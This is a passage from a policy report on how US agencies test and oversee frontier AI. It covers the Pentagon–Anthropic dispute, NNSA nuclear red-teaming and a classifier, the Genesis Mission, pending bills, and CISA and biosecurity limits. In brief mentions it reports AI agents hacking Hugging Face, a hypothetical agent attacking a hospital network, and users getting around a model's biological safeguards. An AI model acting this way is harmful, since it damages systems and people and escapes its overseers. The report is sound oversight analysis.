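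The secret threshold makes it harder for developers to plan, although they can ask whether a model will be covered. The reasons for keeping the hacking tasks secret don't justify hiding the rules for submitting a model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories fear a system discussed with a handful of companies will favor those companies. Some of these laboratories avoid the review because open models are excluded, but they still can't see how their larger competitors get the government's approval or its help choosing early customers.

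The complaint that the order duplicates CAISI's work would be weaker if the two teams compared results, since a second team can catch what the first missed. The order requires the agencies to consult NIST when they design the process, but it doesn't require anyone to send CAISI the scores. Budd's request that the two teams work together is sensible and would take few resources to meet.

Finally, the order includes no duty to report test results to Congress, or even to the president, as NSM-25 did. Members of Congress can't ask about events they don't know have happened. When Budd wrote to the White House about the halt at CAISI, his first footnote cited a newspaper article. Defenders of the order can reply that Congress can pass a reporting law at any time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers consider going further and requiring tests before release.

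## The Defense Department as buyer and tester

The Defense Department doesn't need a new law to test frontier models, because it can refuse to use any model it hasn't tested. It also sets the terms on which it buys them. In 2026 it used those terms mainly to remove developers' limits on military use. Anthropic wouldn't give up two limits, and the resulting dispute went to two federal courts.

### From contract to classified network

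Several offices share responsibility for buying and using AI models. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, negotiated with the company over terms of use. The chief information officer can order a product removed from the department's networks. The military commands use the models in operations.

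Judge Rita Lin described much of the route to military use in her August 27 ruling on the dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department vets the company as well as the product. Its counterintelligence and security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work.

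In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, which doesn't name the companies.

The developer hands its model to the Defense Department or to a contractor that builds it into a larger system. Before anyone uses the model in operations, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and behavior. Testers give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with people's and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic answers their requests but doesn't supervise the tests.

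After approval, the developer has little control over the model. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, change the installed model or switch it off. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the tests again. The government version, Claude Gov, includes software that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything. The remaining limits are the model's training, which can make it refuse a request, and a usage policy that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

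### The rules in NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and to buy from several vendors. He blamed earlier administrations for making the agencies dependent on single suppliers. With several suppliers, the government can also more easily replace a company that refuses its terms.

Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this a demand for "no 'kill switches'", with contract cancellation as the backstop.

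The rule protects troops from a vendor that might shut down a system in the middle of an operation. But if the military lost control of an AI agent, the developer couldn't step in without permission, so the department would need its own people to notice the fault and stop the agent. Trump did require systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, and he made research on this a priority.

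Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for the lawful use of AI, including its effects on Americans' privacy rights. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to these rights. Trump included a standard clause under which nobody can sue the government to enforce the memorandum, so enforcement depends largely on the same chain of command. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

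The White House text sets these deadlines, all of which had passed by December:

| Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomy in weapons, then review it every year | Defense | September 3 |
| Issue a policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Office of Management and Budget | September 3 |
| Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | Science adviser; Office of Management and Budget | September 3 |
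| Change purchasing rules to bring in models from several vendors quickly | Defense; Director of National Intelligence; other agencies with intelligence units | October 3 |
| Write baseline security practices for AI systems | Defense; Director of National Intelligence; NSA | October 3 |
| Start a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | October 3 |
| Train national security staff to use AI | Defense; Director of National Intelligence | October 3 |

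The security practices would complement the partnerships that Defense, the NSA's AI Security Center and others were told to form with companies to prevent theft. The reserve would let the government call on outside specialists. Many people with the right skills work for AI developers, but the public text has no rule for reservists who test their own employer's models.

The instruction to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against administration policy also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for example to keep testing a company's models or sharing threat intelligence with it. The agency head must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

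### The dispute with Anthropic

The conflict began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its policy for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

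Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. The department could have tested that claim. His other argument, which no test of a model can settle, was that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be harmful.

Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would have a veto over the department. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is the department's best argument. A commander can't plan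 an operation that depends on calling a vendor for permission, and a buyer may reasonably choose a supplier with fewer conditions.

Hegseth went further than choosing another supplier. On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that using the act would have implied the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

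Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump gave instructions to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the Defense Department and similar users up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

He made the formal designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, he can exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. In April, Anthropic failed to get the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, suspended. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage the military's AI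 purchases during an active conflict.

MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin permanently blocked the section 3252 designation on August 27. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that the company could not do this once the model was installed. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she said Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding.

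On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company's good intentions didn't matter, because the legal definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

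By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning fits the next version of Claude better than one already installed. It would also apply to almost any developer, since all developers train their models and most teach them to refuse some requests.

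Anthropic made a similar objection on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

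Meanwhile the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk and that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader set of limits than the two restrictions in Lin's account.

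The $200 million agreement was a small part of the department's leverage. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still went public in November, with one designation in force, at a value that Michael's interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. The threat of blacklisting would probably frighten a smaller developer more.

### A customer who also judges safety

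The Defense Department evaluates models as tools and as threats. Its operational testers check whether a model is fit for military work. The NSA, which also answers to the defense secretary, sets the threshold for "covered" models under Order 14409.

Some arrangements keep the department's interests as a buyer from influencing these judgments. Separate staff can do the testing, and cloud providers also run tests. White House advisers review the standard test methods, and Commerce's center has its own agreements with developers. Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, explain in writing why milder measures won't work, and notify Congress. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, who doesn't buy AI models for the department.

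These safeguards failed in Anthropic's case. Michael negotiated over the terms of use and then wrote the risk memo, which said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, neither of which a test of Claude would reveal. The officials who recommended the designation cited a risk analysis from the chief information officer, although the regulations call for one from the under secretary for intelligence. The department later conceded procedural errors.

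Lin also noticed that the department's records didn't explain why its own tests would miss hidden biases in Claude. The department has less to fear from a developer it distrusts if the tests can find hidden restrictions, but if they can't, passing them is weak evidence that any other vendor's model is safe. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin used the same phrase to make the opposite point, that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

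There is still a good case for letting the military test what it uses. Its testers know the missions and can work with classified data. They can also see failures in use that a developer can't, because it has no access to the prompts. Commanders have a strong reason to reject an unreliable weapon, since it could kill their own troops. Amodei acknowledged the department's operational expertise, but said Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail.

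Operational experience is less useful for judging surveillance, because a mistake would harm ordinary Americans who may never learn of it. It also doesn't show what would happen if a model without safeguards leaked to the public. On both questions, the department needs advice from people who don't want the model for themselves.

Developers may also become less candid if they can lose their defense business for giving a warning. Anthropic told a customer that its product wasn't ready for a particular use, which a good tester would want to know. The department could start by following its own regulation and having the under secretary for intelligence, rather than the official negotiating the contract, assess the risk.

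## The Energy Department and its national laboratories

The Energy Department has a role in AI testing because it holds secrets about nuclear weapons. It builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It also oversees 17 national laboratories, ten of which joined the TRAINS taskforce. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design the warheads.

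### Why nuclear tests need cleared staff

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone produces it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The law's literal wording covers a weapon design that a chatbot works out from public textbooks, although Congress wrote it with human physicists in mind.

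Testers without a clearance can't check a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb, because an expert who corrected it for them might reveal classified information. Even a good list of questions is sensitive, because it shows which problems a bomb-maker has to solve. Cleared staff therefore have to write the hardest questions and grade the answers, using computers approved for Restricted Data. Some Defense Department staff can see this data too, but the people who know best whether a design would work are at the Energy Department's laboratories.

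### A nuclear test, step by step

The most detailed public example is the NNSA's work with Anthropic, which began in April 2024, six months before NSM-25 gave Energy a deadline for testing AI models for nuclear risks. The testers first needed the model on a system where they could discuss classified information. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, to arrange this, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that Claude 3 Sonnet was the first frontier model used in a top secret environment.

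NNSA specialists then red-teamed the model to find out whether someone could misuse it to develop weapons. They had until February 2025 to do the same with its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began working on a defense. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about reactors, medicine or policy. NNSA staff wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access, so it presumably leaves out the most sensitive signs.

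Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so to test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more, over 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

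In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that almost three quarters of the prompts were about weapons. If the test used some 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

That is a small sample for a system that monitors real traffic, where nearly all conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have a 45 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 80. Given a million harmless nuclear conversations and 100 dangerous ones, it would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 dangerous ones.

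Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news during a period of heavy news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

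A classifier can recognize a dangerous question even if the model can't answer it. The NNSA's red team was investigating what the model could answer, and its findings aren't public. It's unclear whether the work continued after February 2026, when Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so they could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

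### What else the laboratories offer

According to a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the 17 national laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. The bill also cites the classified and unclassified computing that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) uses to maintain warheads. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, says the agency has been a leading customer for high-performance computers for 30 years because it models thermonuclear explosions.

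Commercial AI has changed that position. Williams said the government "can no longer set the pace", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. In 2026 the NNSA authorized its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, also with Amazon. This could make it easier to test AI models for nuclear risks, because developers already run their models in commercial clouds.

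The laboratories can check a model's chemistry and biology advice by experiment. In one project, AI models will propose molecules that bind rare-earth metals, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory says researchers will test the proposals with experiments and neutron measurements. A similar setup could show whether a model's advice on making a toxic compound works in practice, which a written benchmark such as DualChem can't do. Such tests would come close to weapons work, so the researchers would need strict limits on what they made.

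A developer can work with a laboratory through a cooperative research and development agreement. The laboratory contributes staff and equipment, the developer contributes money, people or technology, and they agree in advance who will own the results. Another option is a user-facility partnership, which gives outsiders time on the laboratory's machines. In a November 2025 order, Trump told the Energy Department to write standard agreements for such partnerships, with rules on trade secrets, cybersecurity and the vetting of outside users.

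These are contracts for joint research. They don't oblige a company to submit a model for testing, and a company that submits one has no duty to fix any problems the laboratory finds unless the contract requires it. The kind of agreement Anthropic used isn't publicly known.

### The Genesis Mission

The November 2025 order mainly gave the Energy Department a much larger assignment, the Genesis Mission. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He told the department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, use both to train scientific models, and create AI agents that help run experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

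The order makes Energy a developer of AI as well as a large user. By October 2026 the first year's portfolio had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* reports that Energy's laboratories led 87 of the first 278 and universities led most of the others. Many projects are ordinary science, such as designing enzymes or controlling a fusion device. The weapons agency also takes part, and used AI to help develop Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle, faster and more cheaply than usual (NNSA, 2026).

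There are no public figures on how much staff time or computing power the laboratories spend on testing commercial models, so outsiders can't measure how much Genesis competes with that work. A shortage of computing power seems less of a concern than a shortage of staff, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one, and industry partners have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing power, model access and other help.

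Qualified people are harder to find, because someone who tests AI models for nuclear risks needs a security clearance, knowledge of weapons and preferably an understanding of how AI models behave. Genesis managers want people with the same mix of skills for national security projects. Oak Ridge is also heavily committed, with a part in six of the 12 larger projects that shared $159 million in October.

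Darío Gil, the Energy under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, said "we are limited by funding" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. Fermilab's director, Norbert Holtkamp, spoke of the need to "do more with less" by sharing resources, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

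Every year the energy secretary must report to the president on the Genesis platform, its research results and its partnerships with companies. The report doesn't have to cover dangers found in AI models, and the duty to report on testing models for nuclear risks ended with NSM-25. Managers who are short of staff tend to favor the work they have to report on, so if Genesis and a model-testing project both request a laboratory's only cleared AI specialist, the laboratory will probably assign the specialist to Genesis.

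Genesis could still help the testers. Scientists who build models learn how those models fail, and the secure cloud and standard contracts are useful for both building and testing. The conflict of interest is a more serious problem. The partners who supply model access probably include developers whose models Energy would test, so an official who reported a serious flaw might upset a company that the department's main science program relies on.

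Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Atomic Energy Commission's weapons and research work later passed to the Energy Department. If the department becomes the main evaluator of AI models while it runs Genesis, it will be promoting AI and judging its dangers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power.

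### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, to make the Energy Department the main evaluator of frontier AI by law. The bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's Executive Order 14110, but it omits the order's lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

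The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program. Every covered developer would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and the ban explicitly includes open-source releases, unlike the leaked framework under Order 14409. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a year of violations would cost $365 million, which the largest developers could afford, but the bill sets no maximum.

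The testers would collect data on the likelihood of deception, weapons use by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and loss of control. The bill's broad definition of loss of control covers a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Chatbots deviate from such rules every day, so the testers would have to decide which deviations matter.

Each developer would get a formal report on the results, but it could release its model even if the report was alarming, as long as it had taken part in the program. The senators designed the program mainly to gather evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven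 years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill includes no money, so the 90-day deadline looks unrealistic. The 2024 bill, which never became law, would have given Energy $2.4 billion a year over five years for AI work that included risk evaluation, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has made little progress either. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. That summer, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the senators then pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

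But the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was promoting a different proposal. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that he and Senator Amy Klobuchar hoped to advance a bill she was writing on AI-enabled nuclear and biological threats.

### Energy or Commerce?

Hawley publicly argued for the bill on the grounds that AI risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). That argument supports mandatory testing by any department. The best reason for choosing Energy is that it already has the cleared staff, secure sites and classified computers that Commerce's small center would have to borrow. This would matter even more if developers had to hand over their weights, because a government copy would be an obvious target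 for foreign spies. Energy has decades of experience guarding weapon designs, although Soviet spies stole secrets from Los Alamos during the Second World War.

The laboratories' general experience with AI is a weaker argument. In Rev's transcript *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, one speaker says that federal agencies turn to Energy's laboratories when they have a problem with AI. His example is a system that finds abandoned oil and gas wells from old maps and records. This work is useful, but it has little in common with testing whether an AI agent will deceive its operators.

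Commerce's center has more relevant experience because it has evaluated frontier models itself. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would build on this by creating an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal would give Energy no comparable power.

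The Energy Department's advantage is greatest in nuclear testing and probably extends to classified work on chemistry and biology. It is much smaller in hacking, where the NSA knows more. The department has no special knowledge of civil liberties or the labor market, which the Hawley–Blumenthal program would also cover.

A narrower House bill, the ATOMIC Act, suits the department better. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* reports that the bill, from Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Sara Jacobs (D-California), would have the laboratories test advanced models only for nuclear-related risks. Developers would have to provide access and technical information, but their trade secrets would be protected.

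The ATOMIC Act's weak point is its investment threshold. It would cover only companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, so a company that had invested less could train a dangerous model without having to show it to the laboratories. The Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, which is based on computing power, would cover that company if its training run was large enough.

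## Homeland Security, Health and the biological and infrastructure risks

The Energy Department controls the laboratories and secrets that nuclear testing requires. The federal government has no such control over the hospitals and water systems that an AI-enabled cyberattack might disable, or over most of the materials someone would need to make a pathogen. Private companies and local authorities own most of the infrastructure, and commercial suppliers sell synthetic DNA. Homeland Security and Health influence these owners and suppliers mainly by giving advice and attaching conditions to federal money.

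### CISA's orders and its advice

Congress created CISA, Homeland Security's cyber agency, in 2018 to coordinate the defense of critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger the country's security, economy or public health. A 2014 law also lets Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey. The directives don't apply to military or intelligence networks.

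In November 2021, CISA ordered agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already using, generally within two weeks for recent ones. Two weeks is a long time if a model can write an attack within hours of finding a flaw. In Executive Order 14409, Trump asked for new directives to speed up agencies' defenses.

A private hospital doesn't have to follow any of these directives. CISA can warn the hospital about threats, scan its systems if it signs up, and send specialists after an attack if it asks for them. The agency can also subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns vulnerable infrastructure equipment, but it can't make the owner fix the equipment. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure operators to report serious attacks within 72 hours once CISA's rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule.

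Order 14409's help for rural hospitals and local utilities is also voluntary. It depends on the hospitals and utilities having someone who can use the tools, and on CISA, which has lost many of its own staff, having someone to teach them.

### The sector agencies

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns each one or more agencies to help it manage risk. Treasury does this for banks, Energy for the power supply, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, and Health for hospitals. CISA does it for several sectors, including information technology.

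These agencies have different powers. Electricity companies must follow cybersecurity standards that a federal regulator approves and enforces. The Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to improve their security after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021. But when the EPA told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, three states sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement within months. A water utility may therefore have much weaker defenses than a power company in the same area, even if the same AI model could attack both.

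Biotechnology is not its own critical infrastructure sector. Two bills from September 2026 would have Homeland Security determine how the existing sectors protect it and have CISA oversee the security of genetic data systems, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The bills would protect biological data from theft, but they wouldn't have CISA test whether an AI model can help someone misuse that data.

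### If an AI agent attacks a private network

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a regional hospital's network and starts shutting down computers. CISA could publish technical traces of the attack so that other hospitals could look for the same intruder, and it could send a team if the hospital agreed. But it couldn't order the developer to stop the agent, the cloud company to cut off the agent's computing power, or the hospital to disconnect its machines.

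The FBI can do more, because it can get a warrant. In 2021 a court let it delete hackers' software from hundreds of private mail servers without asking the owners first. But getting a warrant takes time, and an AI agent could move to other machines in the meantime.

Trump's Order 14409 makes it a priority to prosecute AI-enabled hacking, including hacking through AI agents. The National Law Review takes this as a sign that the administration sees AI threats as a matter for law enforcement as well as national security. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent attacks a hospital without instructions to do so, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, although the hospital could still sue. In the first hours of the attack, the hospital would depend mostly on whether CISA or the FBI could reach someone at the company running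 the agent, and whether that person agreed to switch it off.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

Homeland Security briefly had an AI Safety and Security Board that brought AI developers and infrastructure operators together. Biden asked for the board in Executive Order 14110, and the department announced its 22 members in April 2024. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with infrastructure executives, academics, civil rights leaders and public officials.

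The board could only advise. In November 2024 the department published a framework, written with the board's help, that suggested voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. On the day Trump revoked Order 14110, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. There is no public sign that it has appointed new members.

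The department kept its legal powers after losing the board, but it lost a regular meeting between frontier model developers and the operators of systems those models might attack. Treasury's clearinghouse now works with both groups, but its job is to find and fix software flaws. An operator that wants to discuss how to stop a runaway agent would have to do so elsewhere.

### The 2024 study of weapons threats

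Biden's order also gave Homeland Security 180 days to study how AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office led the work, and the department released the study in June 2024. It concluded that AI could make such weapons easier to develop for people at every level of skill. It also warned that existing weaknesses in biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement would become more dangerous as more researchers used AI. However, the study found that AI could also help detect and respond to an attack.

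The study recommended that agencies and developers cooperate more closely, including on evaluating models and releasing them safely. Four months later, in NSM-25, the Biden White House made Homeland Security an adviser on classified tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks. That role ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum. No version of the roadmap for those tests is public.

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed breaking up the office that led the study and moving its work to other parts of the department.

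### A novice with a chatbot

AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. If a novice used such a system to learn how to make a dangerous virus, several federal bodies could help stop them.

| Body | What it may do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (Commerce) | Test the model and warn its developer | The developer can refuse the test or ignore the warning |
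| Weapons of mass destruction office (Homeland Security) | Assess threats and help cities detect an attack | It can't regulate developers, DNA suppliers or laboratories |
| National Institutes of Health, NIH (Health) | Set conditions for research grants | It has no leverage over people who don't need a grant |
| Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, ASPR (Health) | Advise DNA suppliers; develop and stockpile treatments | It can't make suppliers follow its advice |
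| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (Health), with Agriculture | License work with listed pathogens and toxins | A new or unlisted pathogen may fall outside the rules |
| White House science office | Set screening rules for federally funded buyers of DNA | Private buyers don't have to follow them |
| FBI | Investigate suspects and vet people who work with listed pathogens | It can't order a developer to change a model |

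The Federal Select Agent Program handles the licensing of listed pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties beyond that program. The Department of Agriculture runs the part of the program that protects crops and livestock. It also funds research, so it can attach conditions to its grants, as NIH does.

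The novice doesn't need a grant and may never apply for a license, so the AI company's own staff could be the first to notice them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had got around its models' biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. No federal statute generally requires a developer to tell the FBI about such users. If the developer does, agents can act before anyone makes a weapon, because developing a biological agent for use as a weapon is already a crime. But it is hard to tell a curious student from a would-be attacker, and a developer that reported every suspicious conversation would overwhelm the FBI with false alarms.

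Biological materials are also difficult to stop at the border. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that customs agents can seize suspicious material but lack standard protocols for identifying it. An unlabeled sample of laboratory-made DNA can look just like a routine sample.

Health has more direct authority over professional research. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against high-risk life sciences research, including dangerous "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that some research is too risky to pursue and that scientists, institutions and funders would be accountable for how they assess the risks.

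The policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify such a pathogen from a computer design. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including building the AI model that produced the design, unless a country or organization of concern is involved. This is a reasonable line for a research policy, since most biological models have peaceful uses and a design may not work in a laboratory. But it means the policy doesn't restrict a company that releases a dangerous model without doing experiments.

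*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies AI model safeguards and DNA synthesis oversight as two critical places to stop an attack. The federal government has binding rules only for DNA synthesis, and only for some buyers.

### Rules for ordering DNA

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening can stop a novice who already has good advice from a chatbot but still needs the physical material.

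Health published voluntary guidance for suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids in 2010 and updated it in 2023. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made screening a condition of federal research money. Researchers were to buy only from suppliers that said they complied. The funding agencies, including Defense, Energy and Agriculture, were to start enforcing this on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024).

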